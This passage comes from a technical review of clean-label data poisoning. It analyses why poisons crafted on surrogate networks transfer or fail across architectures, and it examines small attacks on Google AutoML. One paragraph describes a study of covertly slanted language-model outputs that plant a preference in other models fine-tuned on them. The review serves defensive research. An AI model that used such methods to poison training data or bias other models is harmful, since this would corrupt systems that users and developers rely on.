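where the two gradients inside the brackets are taken with respect to the weights. The attack therefore increases the dot product between the target's gradient and the poison's gradient. Gradient matching increases the same dot product after dividing it by the lengths of the gradients. The first-order attack gets there with ordinary gradients only, which saves time compared with MetaPoison: 48 seconds instead of 95 for each step on one ResNet-20 surrogate, with 500 poisons.

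Zheng and Li used eight surrogate networks of a single architecture and kept training them while adjusting the poisons. They targeted three bird images with poisoned dog images at a 1% budget and trained ten victim networks for each target, so every rate comes from 30 victims.

| Surrogate architecture | ConvNetBN victims | VGG-13 victims | ResNet-20 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN | 96.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
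| VGG-13 | 76.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

(The published table doesn't label which side is the surrogate. This reading gives ResNet-20 poisons an average of 88.3% on the other two networks, which matches the text of the paper. The text gives 80.0% for ConvNetBN and 75.0% for VGG-13, where the table gives 75.0% and 76.7%.)

Poisons made on ResNet-20 again transferred best. But VGG-13 poisons worked about as well on ResNet-20 as ResNet-20 poisons did on VGG-13, with a difference of only two victims out of 30. The strong asymmetry that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their attack or to their version of VGG13.

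These rates come from only three target birds and could easily change with others. If targets vary as much as in the invented mix used earlier, the standard error of each rate is about 18 points, nearly all of it from the choice of targets. The high rates against all six unfamiliar pairings are better evidence than any single comparison in the table, though all six use the same three birds.

A larger problem is that Zheng and Li blended a copy of the target, at 10% opacity, into every poison. This can change a colour value by up to 25 out of 255, about three times the benchmark's bound of 8. A mislabelled copy of the target would work as a poison on any architecture, so some of the transfer may come from the blended copy instead of the optimised perturbation.

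One transfer test did leave out the copy. In it, airplane poisons made on ConvNetBN were meant to stop a particular airplane from being classified as an airplane. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of attempts over all three architectures, but any wrong label counted as a success, and the perturbation bound was 16.

### Why do the ResNet-to-VGG results disagree?

Poisons made on a ResNet succeeded against a VGG network more than 70% of the time in two studies and 8% of the time in the third. The experiments differed in many ways.

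| | MetaPoison | First-order attack | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success from ResNet to VGG | Over 70% | 83% | 8% |
| Surrogate and victim | ResNet20, VGG13 | ResNet-20, VGG-13 | ResNet-18, VGG11 |
| Number of surrogates | 24 | 8 | 1 (7% success with 4) |
| Surrogates during the attack | Keep training | Keep training | Fixed after training |
| Perturbation bound | 8 | 8 or 16 | 8 |
| Limit on colour shifts | 0.04 | 0.02 | No colour shifts |
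| Copy of the target in the poisons | No | 10% opacity | No |
| Victims trained with crops and flips | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Targets | 10 birds, dog poisons | 3 birds, dog poisons | 100 random cases |

The benchmark's greater difficulty explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Gradient matching succeeded on only 45% of ResNet-18 victims in the benchmark, while MetaPoison succeeded on 72% of ResNet20 victims in its own tests. If the adversarial losses for all targets and victims in the benchmark followed one normal distribution, going from ResNet-18 to VGG11 would raise the average loss by about 1.3 standard deviations. The same rise would cut a 72% success rate to about 24%, not to 70%.

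**Number and training of surrogates.** Geiping and colleagues tested only one of these changes on its own, adding more fully trained ResNet-18s, and it did not help. However, they used at most four. MetaPoison's surrogates cover many stages of training, and those of the first-order attack keep changing between steps. Poisons that have to work on a network at many stages of training might depend less on details of its architecture, which seems a promising explanation but is untested.

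The objective is less likely to be responsible, because the first-order attack increases almost the same quantity as gradient matching and still transferred well. However, its faint copies of the target may also have helped it transfer.

MetaPoison's colour shifts give it more freedom than the benchmark's bound allows. Zheng and Li show a dog that turned green at MetaPoison's colour limit of 0.04, so they halved the limit. They still got good transfer, but the copy of the target may have made up for the lost strength. Huang and colleagues varied the colour limit for one bird, but only on a single architecture. They had already set it to zero for a comparison on fine-tuned victims, so it would be easy to test transfer without colour shifts.

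Crops and flips barely weakened MetaPoison's poisons on ConvNetBN, but Huang and colleagues didn't test these augmentations together with a change of architecture. Two changes that each raise the adversarial loss slightly can weaken the attack more when combined, particularly for targets near the boundary between success and failure.

MetaPoison's high success rates depend partly on victim networks that are easier to poison. ResNet20 reached about 80% validation accuracy in the MetaPoison tests, while ResNet-18 reaches about 92% in the training set-up of Geiping and colleagues. In that set-up, MetaPoison succeeded only 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18, even with a bound of 16. Poisons that fail on a well-trained VGG11 might likewise work on a less accurate VGG13. ResNet20 is also much smaller than ResNet-18, and a small surrogate might produce more general poisons. These studies don't directly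 test either idea.

Ten target birds are a small sample, but chance in choosing them would produce an error of around 10 points, not 60. The choice of classes probably doesn't explain the result either, because dog poisons against birds were about average among the class pairs that Huang and colleagues tried on one architecture. Poisons may still transfer better for some class pairs than for others.

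VGG11 has two fewer layers than VGG13 and otherwise the same design, which seems too small a difference to matter much. Batch normalisation is harder to judge, because MetaPoison's VGG13 had none and Geiping and colleagues don't state whether their VGG11 had it. If VGG11 had none either, batch normalisation can't explain the gap. If VGG11 did have it, VGG11 was more like ResNet-18 in this respect than VGG13 was like ResNet20, and one would expect better transfer. Batch normalisation could then explain the gap only if it makes a victim more resistant to poisons made on another architecture, and none of these experiments isolates that effect.

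Running both attacks in both set-ups would be the quickest way to narrow this down. The benchmark's transfer test did not include MetaPoison, and the tests on the three small networks did not include gradient matching. If MetaPoison poisons made on ResNet-18 also failed on the benchmark's VGG11, the difference would come from the networks, the training or the targets. If they succeeded, it would come from the attack, and the experimenter could then test removing the colour shifts and freezing the surrogates separately.

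Such a test could be small. With 20 random targets and one victim network per target, the standard error would be about 6 points at a success rate of 8% and 10 points at 70%, small enough to tell those two rates apart. MetaPoison usually takes about six GPU-hours per target on ConvNetBN, so making the poisons would take at least 120 GPU-hours.

### Fine-tuned victims

Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope make poisons using surrogate networks with different architectures, and their tests included victim networks whose architecture was not among the surrogates'. The VGG11 experiment lacked this comparison. However, these tests posed an easier problem, because the victims had already been trained on CIFAR-10 images before they learned from 500 more, five of them poisons, and because the perturbation bound was 25.5, more than three times the benchmark's.

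Zhu and colleagues used six architectures to make poisons meant to get frogs labelled as ships, then tested them on those six and two new ones, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. When only the last layer of the victim network was retrained, the Convex Polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more on most of the eight architectures. The feature collision attack, using the same networks to make its poisons, did not exceed 50% on any of them.

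Bullseye Polytope did somewhat better in the same test. Aghakhani and colleagues improved it further by passing each poison through every surrogate three times, with dropout switching off different units each time, and averaging the features. This version succeeded on 47% of victims when the targets were frogs, and on 41% across all 90 pairs of classes with five targets each. Both figures are averages over all eight networks, six of which had the same architecture as one of the surrogates.

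Transfer became more uneven when every layer of the victim networks was retrained. Zhu and colleagues reduced the surrogates to four architectures (SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29 and DPN92), leaving MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 as victims with architectures not used to make the poisons. When they built the polytope in several layers, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of the four surrogate architectures, but GoogLeNet remained very difficult to attack.

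Aghakhani and colleagues also found that GoogLeNet was an exception. Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by about 18 points on average against MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, or 24 points with repeated dropout. GoogLeNet was the only victim on which it didn't gain at least 10 points. Both groups attribute this to GoogLeNet's design, which is less similar to the surrogates' designs than those of the other victims are. The surrogates all descend from ResNet or use similar shortcuts, while GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side.

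A mixed set of surrogates can therefore help an attacker against an architecture outside the set, as long as that architecture isn't too different from the surrogates. Adding more ResNet-like surrogates probably wouldn't be enough to make the poisons work on GoogLeNet or VGG11.

An attack can still fail when the victim's architecture is among the surrogates. When Zhu and colleagues attacked only the last layer's features but let the victims retrain every layer, the attack never succeeded on ResNet50, which was a surrogate, and did best on ResNet18, which was not. They suggest that lower-capacity networks are easier to poison in this setting because they are worse at separating the target from the poisons.

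The reverse happened when the surrogates and victims shared no training images and the victims retrained only the last layer. In that setting, the poisons transferred better to high-capacity networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than to SENet18 and MobileNetV2, so no single ranking of architectures by vulnerability fits both results.

Poisons also succeeded much more often when the surrogates shared training data with the victim. Without shared data, Bullseye Polytope's average success in last-layer retraining fell from over 40% to 20–25%, although the surrogates in that test also had half as much data, which may explain some of the drop. In the CIFAR-10 transfer tests on victims trained from scratch, the attacker always had the victim's data set, so an attacker who has to collect similar images independently may succeed less often.

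### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor attack can depend much less on the surrogate. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks in which one trigger, a small white square, leads to different wrong labels depending on what the image shows. To choose the labels, the attacker groups classes that a surrogate represents similarly, such as cats and dogs, and gives each group a wrong label that is far away in feature space, such as "truck".

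Wang and colleagues always attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, but changed the surrogate's architecture to VGG16 or MobileNetV2 and its optimiser between SGD and Adam. No change moved the attack success rate by more than 3.28 percentage points. With triggers on 0.2% of the training images, for example, the rate was 73.0% with a matching surrogate and 69.7% with a VGG16 trained using Adam. With triggers on 1%, no surrogate did more than 1.5 points worse than the matching one. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

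The experiment differs from the transfer tests above in two ways. First, the surrogate determines only which wrong label each class gets, not the trigger's pixels, and any reasonable network will treat cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks. Second, the success rate is the share of triggered test images that get the wrong label, whereas in the transfer tests it is the share of victims that mislabel one particular image.

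Backdoor attacks that optimise the poisons' pixels on a surrogate are a fairer comparison. Geiping and colleagues list two of these from the benchmark beside their own results. With poisons made on ResNet-18, one succeeded 0–2% of the time on the three victim architectures and the other 0–4%. Both failed on ResNet-18 too, so we can't use them to judge transfer. But they show that a backdoor isn't always easy to plant on an unknown network. The white square has an advantage because its pattern doesn't have to be tuned to any network.

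### Marking a data set

Transfer would also matter to someone with an honest reason to poison images. Huang and colleagues suggest that the owner of copyrighted images could alter them slightly so that any network trained on them mislabels one secret target image. If a suspect model later gave the target the intended wrong label, that would be evidence that its developer had used the images. The owner normally wouldn't know the model's architecture, so alterations that work only on ResNets would fail in many cases.

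Planting several marks would strengthen the evidence. Suppose an owner plants ten marks and accuses a model only if at least two show up, and an unmarked model produces each wrong label 1% of the time. If the marks act independently, the owner would falsely accuse an unmarked model about 0.4% of the time. If each mark transfers 35% of the time, as with the mixed surrogates on VGG11, the owner would detect 91% of the models trained on the images, compared with only 19% at a transfer rate of 8%.

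Planting many marks weakens each one, though. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching on several targets at once, with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim:

| Targets | Poison budget | Success rate per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 4 | 1% | 36% |
| 1 | 4% | 95% |
| 4 | 4% | 65% |
| 16 | 4% | 18% |

Even if an owner knew the architecture and could poison 4% of the training set, each of sixteen marks would show up less than a fifth of the time. An owner whose images make up a tiny part of a large data set could poison a much smaller share.

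Choosing a target is also difficult. To avoid accusing an innocent developer, the owner needs an image that unmarked networks almost never mislabel, but Xu and colleagues found such images the hardest to poison.

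## Why do poisons transfer between some networks and not others?

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula that separates a victim's general resistance to attack from a mismatch between victim and surrogate. It identifies two main factors behind transfer, the victim's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, and defines three quantities for measuring them.

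### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

The formula is easiest to follow for a test-time attack, which alters the test image x itself. The attacker finds a change δ that works on the surrogate and uses it on the victim. Demontis and colleagues define transferability T as the victim's loss on the altered image:

T = ℓᵥ(x + δ) ≈ ℓᵥ(x) + δ · gᵥ

Here gᵥ is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, and the approximation holds for small changes. If the length of δ can be at most ε, the best change for the surrogate points along the surrogate's own gradient, gₛ. The victim's loss then rises by about

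ε · S · R, where S = ‖gᵥ‖ and R = (gₛ · gᵥ) / (‖gₛ‖ ‖gᵥ‖)

S is the victim's sensitivity and doesn't depend on the surrogate. R is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. An attacker who could craft the poison on the victim itself would get R = 1, so R is the share of the effect that remains after transfer.

A low R doesn't always mean a weak attack. With ε = 0.5, the loss rises by 0.3 for a victim with S = 2 and R = 0.3, but by 0.4 for one with S = 8 and R = 0.1.

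Poisoning studies usually limit the change to each pixel to at most ε, rather than limiting the total length of the change. The best change then moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. If the surrogate's and victim's gradients have the same sign on pixels that make up 60% of the total absolute value of the victim's gradient, and opposite signs on the other 40%, the attack keeps 60 − 40 = 20% of its full effect on the victim.

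The third quantity, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on other samples of data:

V = E[ℓₛ²] − (E[ℓₛ])²

If V is large, the attacker may have exploited a quirk of one surrogate that other networks don't share.

A model's complexity is how closely it can fit its training data. Strong regularisation lowers complexity, and usually lowers S and V too. Demontis and colleagues warn that S and V are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so these measures can't show whether VGG11 is more vulnerable than ResNet-18. R can be used to compare different surrogates.

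For poisoning, ℓᵥ becomes the victim's loss on clean validation data after training, and gᵥ is the gradient of that loss with respect to a poison's pixels. Computing gᵥ therefore requires differentiating through the whole training process.

### Experiments with test-time attacks

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten eights and nines and on Android malware. Their surrogates were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks, each with a strongly and a weakly regularised version. They used random forests as additional victims. For the digits, the surrogate and the victim each had 5,900 training images, with none in common.

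Within each learning algorithm, the strongly regularised victim was harder to attack, and the strongly regularised surrogate produced attacks that transferred better. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. On the digits, R correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of the victim's error under a transferred attack to its error under a direct one, and at 0.99 with the similarity between the pixel changes that the attacker found on the two models.

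### Experiments with poisoning

The poisoning experiments used much smaller training sets of either 500 images of eights and nines or 300 photographs of faces. For the faces, the task was to recognise one person among six. The attacker wanted to raise the overall error rate and could add poisons until they made up 20% of the digit training set. The surrogates were the same kinds of models as before, except neural networks, because Demontis and colleagues considered efficient attacks of this type on neural networks an open problem. Neural networks and random forests were used only as victims. Each result averages ten random splits of the data.

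Sensitivity mattered here too. Weakly regularised victims were significantly more vulnerable for all four learning algorithms on the digits and for three of the four on the faces. R again correlated with how well the attacks transferred.

The best surrogates for poisoning were generally regularised about as much as the victim, not as strongly as possible. Aligning the gradients mattered more than lowering V, and for support vector machines a higher V was even associated with better transfer. On the faces, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly for any of the four algorithms. An attacker who always chose a simple surrogate, as advised for test-time attacks, could therefore do worse at poisoning.

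The neural networks resisted poisons made on strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that large models can fit such unusual training images without changing how they classify the others.

These results apply only partly to deep networks. A support vector machine or a logistic regression has essentially one solution for a given training set, so the attacker can calculate how a poison would change it. A ResNet trained from scratch can reach many different solutions, depending on the random seed. Those attacks also added poisons to raise the overall error, whereas a clean-label attacker alters existing images to change one prediction.

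The advice to match the victim's regularisation has weak support on deep networks. Huang and colleagues made poisons on surrogates trained without regularisation, and the poisons still worked well on victims trained with it. The split into sensitivity and alignment is more general, since it follows from a first-order approximation that applies to any smooth loss. Geiping and colleagues cite the test-time result as a reason to expect alignment to be a useful measure for poisoning too.

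### Adding up the training steps

Gradient matching uses a different cosine from R. R compares the pixel gradients of two networks. Gradient matching compares two weight gradients inside one network: ∇A, which would mislabel the target, and ∇T, which the victim follows in training. To first order, a training step with learning rate α changes the adversarial loss by

−α ‖∇A‖ ‖∇T‖ cos

This is the leading term of the adversarial descent argument. Like S, the lengths and the learning rate set how much the victim can move, and the cosine determines how much of that movement helps the attacker.

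Suppose, using invented numbers, that poisons produce an average cosine of 0.10 on the surrogate's architecture but only 0.02 on another, and that ‖∇A‖ ‖∇T‖ is 0.1 on both. Training follows the schedule Geiping and colleagues used for ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 391 steps per epoch, but omits momentum.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Steps | Fall in loss, cosine 0.10 | Fall in loss, cosine 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
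| 1–14 | 0.1 | 5,474 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 15–24 | 0.01 | 3,910 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 25–40 | 0.001 or less | 6,256 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| All | | 15,640 | 5.9 | 1.2 |

A single step at the highest learning rate lowers the loss by 0.001 on a network with the surrogate's architecture and by 0.0002 on the other network, and neither change would be noticeable. But if the loss starts at 4 and has to fall below zero for the attack to succeed, it ends at −1.9 on the first network and 2.8 on the second, so the attack succeeds on the first and clearly fails on the second. The break-even cosine, at which the loss would end at zero, is about 0.07.

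An easier target, whose loss starts at 1, would get the wrong label on both networks. Poor transfer should therefore occur mainly on hard targets. Published transfer rates are averages over targets, so they can't confirm this.

The real lengths and cosines change during training, and the approximation ignores curvature. If the lengths stayed roughly constant, more than 90% of the effect would come from the first 14 epochs, before the learning rate drops. Unlike gradient matching, MetaPoison tunes the poisons on networks from those early epochs, which may be one reason its poisons transferred better.

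Small losses of alignment can also have large effects because the clean images reduce alignment after the early epochs, as Geiping and colleagues measured on an unpoisoned ResNet-18. Suppose the clean images contribute −0.02 to the cosine on both architectures. The poisons must then contribute 0.12 for a net cosine of 0.10 on one network, and 0.04 for a net cosine of 0.02 on the other. A two-thirds drop in the poisons' contribution therefore cuts the net cosine by four fifths, and a five-sixths drop would reduce it to zero.

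### Is VGG11 insensitive or misaligned?

The benchmark test with a mixed set of surrogates showed that the ResNet-18 poisons failed on VGG11 mainly because they didn't transfer.

The normal model used earlier for the adversarial loss gives an estimate of how much each cause contributes, if the spread of losses is the same on both networks. Under this model, with one ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the average loss was about 1.3 standard deviations higher on VGG11 than on ResNet-18. With the mixed set, the gap was about 0.4. So roughly 70% of the original gap came from using poisons made for a different architecture, and at most 30% came from VGG11 being harder to poison. The split is approximate because each success rate comes from 100 trials and the poisons made with the mixed set had to work on three architectures at once.

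An experimenter could test this directly, with little compute, by training VGG11 on ResNet-18 poisons and recording the cosine between ∇A and each batch's gradient, as Geiping and colleagues did for ResNet-18 victims. If misalignment causes the failures, the average cosine should be near zero or negative on VGG11 and clearly positive on ResNet-18.

### Batch normalisation

Huang and colleagues suspect that VGG13 makes weaker poisons than ResNet20 because it lacks batch normalisation, which might have a regularising effect while the attacker makes the poisons. This is plausible because, with batch normalisation, the other images in each batch add randomness to a poison's gradient, which could keep the poison from relying on details of one network.

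However, none of their experiments isolates the effect. VGG13 and ResNet20 also differ in skip connections, width and number of weights. Zheng and Li found no strong asymmetry when they used their attack on the same three designs.

In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, R is the same in both directions, so either VGG13 is more sensitive than ResNet20 or it is a poor surrogate for making poisons. If it is a poor surrogate, poisons made on it should also be weak on other VGG13s and on ConvNetBN. If it is more sensitive, poisons from every surrogate should work better on it than on ResNet20.

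The conjecture also concerns poisons made on a VGG network, but in the benchmark, poisons made on ResNet-18 failed to transfer to VGG11. ResNet-18 has batch normalisation, so that failure can't be due to a surrogate that lacks it.

To test the conjecture, an experimenter could make poisons for the same ten birds on VGG13 with and without batch normalisation, and train ResNet20 victims on each set. Because batch normalisation lets networks train at higher learning rates, the experimenter should train the VGG13 that has it at two rates, including the one that suits the plain version.

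### Copies of one network and mixed sets

An attacker can reduce overfitting to a single surrogate by varying that surrogate. Zhu and colleagues found that using dropout while making the poisons improved transfer to fine-tuned victims.

But such overfitting can't be the main reason the poisons fail on VGG11. Poisons made with one ResNet-18 often worked on new ResNet-18s, and using four surrogates didn't improve results on VGG11. The poisons seem to depend on something that all ResNet-18s share and VGG11 lacks.

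A simple mathematical model shows why copies and mixed sets should have such different effects. It divides a network's pixel gradient into three perpendicular parts: one common to all image networks, one common to a family of architectures, and one specific to a single trained network. Their squared lengths are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which are again invented numbers. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 count as one family.

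A ResNet-18 surrogate and a ResNet-18 victim share the common and family parts, so the cosine between their gradients is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A VGG11 victim shares only the common part, so its cosine with the surrogate is 0.1. Averaging the gradients of four ResNet-18s shrinks the network-specific part from 0.6 to 0.15 but leaves the family part unchanged. The average has length √(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.15) = 0.74, and its cosine with the VGG11 gradient is 0.1/0.74 = 0.13.

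| Surrogates | Cosine with a ResNet-18 victim | Cosine with a VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Unlimited ResNet-18s | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Two ResNet-18s, two MobileNetV2s, two VGG11s | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Adding more copies can never raise the cosine with VGG11 above 0.16, because averaging doesn't remove what the copies have in common. Including two VGG11s adds the missing part that the VGG family shares, and lowers the cosine with ResNet-18 only slightly. This pattern is close to the one that Geiping and colleagues measured, although the cosines are not success rates.

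In this model, variety among the surrogates also helps against a victim from a family the attacker left out, but more slowly. Two networks from each of ten families would give a cosine of 0.25 with a victim from an eleventh. This fits the tests on fine-tuned victims, where surrogates that all resembled ResNet did poorly on GoogLeNet.

Demontis and colleagues propose using a single strongly regularised surrogate in test-time attacks, which takes less compute than a set of surrogates. In the model above, regularisation would help against VGG11 only as far as it shrinks the family part as well as the network-specific part. An attacker could check this by making poisons on a heavily regularised ResNet-18 and testing them on VGG11.

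### Do the networks learn different features?

The part of the gradient that a family of networks shares presumably reflects what the networks learn, or how their layers pass gradients back to the pixels. MobileNetV2 has both batch normalisation and skip connections, like ResNet-18, and poisons made on ResNet-18 transferred to it much better than to VGG11. It is uncertain how much better, because Geiping and colleagues report a 36% success rate on MobileNetV2, while the online results table of Schwarzschild and colleagues gives 25% for the same attack. The two sources give identical figures for ResNet-18 and VGG11. At 25%, the drop from ResNet-18's 45% would be about three standard errors, and MobileNetV2 would belong only partly to ResNet-18's family.

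ResNet and VGG networks still have a lot in common. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes poisons made on ResNet-18 to lower overall accuracy. VGG-19 networks trained on them in the ordinary way reached only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, similar to the 37–42% for ResNet-18 across several versions of the attack. Targeted poisons may transfer less easily because they have to move one image towards one label, and the pixel changes that do this may be more specific to an architecture. An attacker without a particular target can use any pattern that disrupts learning, and may find one that works on both architectures.

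To separate the effects of features from those of gradient paths, an experimenter could compare networks that differ in one component, such as a ResNet-18 with and without its skip connections. For each pair, the experimenter would compute the gradient of the gradient-matching loss with respect to the poisons' pixels in each network, then take the cosine between the two gradients. This cosine is the nearest equivalent of R for gradient matching. Both gradients have one entry per pixel value, so they can be compared even when the networks have different numbers of weights.

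### A language-model attack that crosses architectures

Some poisons for language models transfer far more easily. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short answers to ordinary requests under a hidden instruction to favour a certain person, country or religion. They removed answers with detectable references to the favoured subject, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. The preference appeared in nearly all pairings of writer and trained model, including pairings across companies, although its strength varied.

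Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn similar associations between wording and topics during pretraining, so a subtle slant in text written by one model has a similar effect on another. They haven't identified which features of the text are responsible.

If they are right, the mechanism differs from gradient matching. Their attacker doesn't tune the poisons to any network's gradients, so the poisons are less likely to overfit to one network. The victims also start with much of the relevant knowledge, whereas a VGG11 trained from scratch starts with random weights. In the main experiments, all the fine-tuning data came from the slanted model, while the CIFAR-10 attack had a poison budget of 1%. The goal was also different: a general preference that shows up in answers to many questions, rather than a wrong label for one image.

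## Do poisons work on commercial AutoML services?

AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that designs and trains a model with little input from its user. Companies sell it as a service in which a customer uploads labelled images and gets a classifier a few hours later. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) lists Google, Microsoft and IBM among the providers.

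A commercial AutoML service is a harder test of transfer than a laboratory network, because the attacker can't find out the victim's architecture or copy its training. Two groups tested poisons on Google Cloud AutoML Vision, and both succeeded some of the time. Both tests were very small, so neither gives a good estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

### What the service hides

According to Huang and colleagues, a customer of the Google service could upload a data set, limit the training time, and choose how fast the finished model had to respond. Google did not disclose the architecture or any details of training.

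Google Cloud's *Class ImageClassificationModelMetadata (1.0.2)*, a reference page for programmers, lists two kinds of model. Cloud models, the default, ran on Google's servers, and "mobile" models were smaller ones for phones. The customer set a training limit in node hours, each equal to one machine working for an hour. The limit could be 1 to 100 node hours for mobile models (24 by default) and 8 to 800 for cloud models (192 by default). Training ended early if the model stopped improving.

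Several of the hidden choices could change the result of an attack:

- **The starting weights.** Google Cloud describes its AutoML products as using both transfer learning, which starts from a pretrained network, and automatic architecture search. It doesn't specify which of these applied to a given image model, so the victims in the two tests may not have started from random weights.
- **The treatment of the images.** The software may resize, crop or flip them. Random crops and flips greatly weaken gradient matching if the attacker hasn't prepared for them.
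- **The division of the data.** An AutoML service normally holds back some of the uploaded images to check the model. If it holds back a tenth of them at random, about a tenth of the poisons never take part in training.
- **The stopping point.** Stopping a little earlier or later might change the label of a borderline target.

### Ten birds

Huang and colleagues reused poisons they had made on ResNet20, which were dog images altered to make models classify ten particular test birds as dogs. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with these images included and trained mobile models for one node hour each, the shortest time the service allowed. They trained 20 models, two for each bird, and apparently repeated this at each of several poison budgets.

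The success rate was above 15% at budgets as low as 0.5%, which is 250 dog images, and validation accuracy hardly changed. With 20 models, a rate above 15% should mean that at least four labelled their bird "dog". The axis on the chart of success rates is labelled only up to 20%, so the rate apparently stayed below 30% even at larger budgets. The same kind of poisons succeeded more than 70% of the time on all three small laboratory networks at a budget of 1%.

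The 20 models aren't independent tests, because each pair shared a bird and a set of poisons. If they were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate from 6% to 44% (a 95% exact interval). Two birds could have got the wrong label both times, which would suggest that the target image matters as much on Google's service as in the laboratory. Or four birds could have got it once each, which would suggest that luck in training matters more. Huang and colleagues report only the average, which doesn't show how the successes were distributed.

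The test also lacks a proper baseline. Huang and colleagues show a screenshot of an unpoisoned AutoML model classifying a target bird, but don't report how often unpoisoned models label such birds "dog". Suppose they do so 5% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, four or more would occur among 20 models only 1.6% of the time. But every model might mislabel the same birds. If 5% of birds always get the label "dog", a sample of ten contains at least two of them about 9% of the time, and two are enough to produce four successes without any poisoning.

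This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because unpoisoned laboratory networks usually labelled these ten birds correctly. A baseline would also have taken little extra training, since two clean models, each classifying all ten birds, would have given 20 labels to compare.

### One otter

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on the same service with ImageNet. The service accepted at most a million images, so they uploaded no more than 950 training images per class, just under 950,000 in total, plus the 50,000 validation images. They made the poisons on one publicly available ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet set.

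The target was the otter from the first of the ten ImageNet cases, and the intended label was "Labrador retriever". The poison budget was 0.1%, or about 950 images, which again covers nearly every Labrador image in the upload.

Geiping and colleagues trained five mobile models on this data set, with a limit of ten node hours each. Each model classified 69% of the validation images correctly. "Labrador retriever" was the top prediction for the otter in one run and among the top five predictions in every run.

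| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | CIFAR-10 | Most of ImageNet |
| Surrogates | 24 ResNet20s | One ResNet-18 |
| Poison budget | 0.5% and others | 0.1% |
| Perturbation bound | 8, plus colour shifts | 32 |
| Targets | 10 birds | 1 otter |
| Models per target | 2 | 5 |
| Training limit per model | 1 node hour | 10 node hours |
| Target got the wanted label | Over 15% of models | 1 model of 5 |

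The otter attack worked once in five attempts by the usual definition of success. The 95% exact confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.5% to 72%, so the result doesn't rule out an attack that almost never works on this otter, or one that usually does.

The top-five result is better evidence that the poisons had an effect. It isn't a successful attack, because an image can have the wanted label in fifth place and still get its correct label. But five out of five would be an unlikely coincidence unless clean models also put "Labrador retriever" in the top five for this otter about half the time. They might, since otters and Labradors are both brown, furry animals. Geiping and colleagues don't report any clean AutoML models, though training one or two would have shown whether the label was already near the top.

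Even with a precise success rate for this otter, we would know little about other images. Success varies so much between targets that the attack might have always failed or always worked in the other nine cases.

The perturbation bound of 32 was also unusually large. It lets each colour value change by an eighth of its full range, so a person checking the images is more likely to notice the changes. In the laboratory, Geiping and colleagues had compromised a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet in eight cases out of ten with a bound of 8 and half the poison budget. They write that the attack on AutoML required larger perturbations, but don't report how it did with smaller ones.

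### Is this a credible threat?

Huang and colleagues conclude that poisoning is a credible threat to real systems, including popular commercial services. Geiping and colleagues likewise call it a credible threat to large-scale deep learning.

There is a reasonable case for this view. Neither group tailored its poisons to Google's service, and each made them using a single architecture. More varied surrogates might have worked better, since one of them would have been more likely to resemble Google's network. An attacker with an account could also train test models on the service and keep only the poisons that worked. And since validation accuracy looks normal either way, the attacker loses little by failing. A one-in-six chance might be enough for an attacker who can try again when the customer retrains the model.

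However, both groups knew exactly which images the victim would train on, which an outsider rarely would. The otter attack also altered nearly all the images in one class. Huang and colleagues recommend that no single source supply a large share of a training set or of any one class. A customer who followed that advice would have prevented the otter attack in the form tested.

Both groups also used the same type of mobile model, mobile-high-accuracy-1, and neither tested the default cloud type, possibly because of cost. The smallest limit for a cloud model was eight node hours, so repeating the bird test would have meant budgeting for 160 node hours instead of 20. Google didn't disclose the mobile model's architecture, but if it resembled MobileNetV2, it may have been relatively easy to poison, since poisons made on ResNet-18 transfer to MobileNetV2 much better than to VGG11.

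The two tests show that someone who doesn't know how a commercial model is built can sometimes make it mislabel a chosen image. The risk to customers may not be 15% or 20%, because nobody knows how the targets, the model type and the attacker's access in these tests compare with those in a real attack.

### Are automatically designed networks easier to poison?

Software designs the network in a commercial AutoML service, which might make it either more or less vulnerable than a ResNet. Pang and colleagues studied neural architecture search, the part of AutoML that chooses how to arrange a network's layers. They compared architectures from ten search methods with seven that people had designed, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG.

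Most of these methods design a small block of layers, called a cell, and repeat it to build the network. One method, DARTS, starts with each connection in the cell as a weighted mixture of candidate operations, such as a 3-by-3 convolution or a skip connection. It adjusts the mixing weights to lower the validation loss, then keeps only the operation with the largest weight on each connection.

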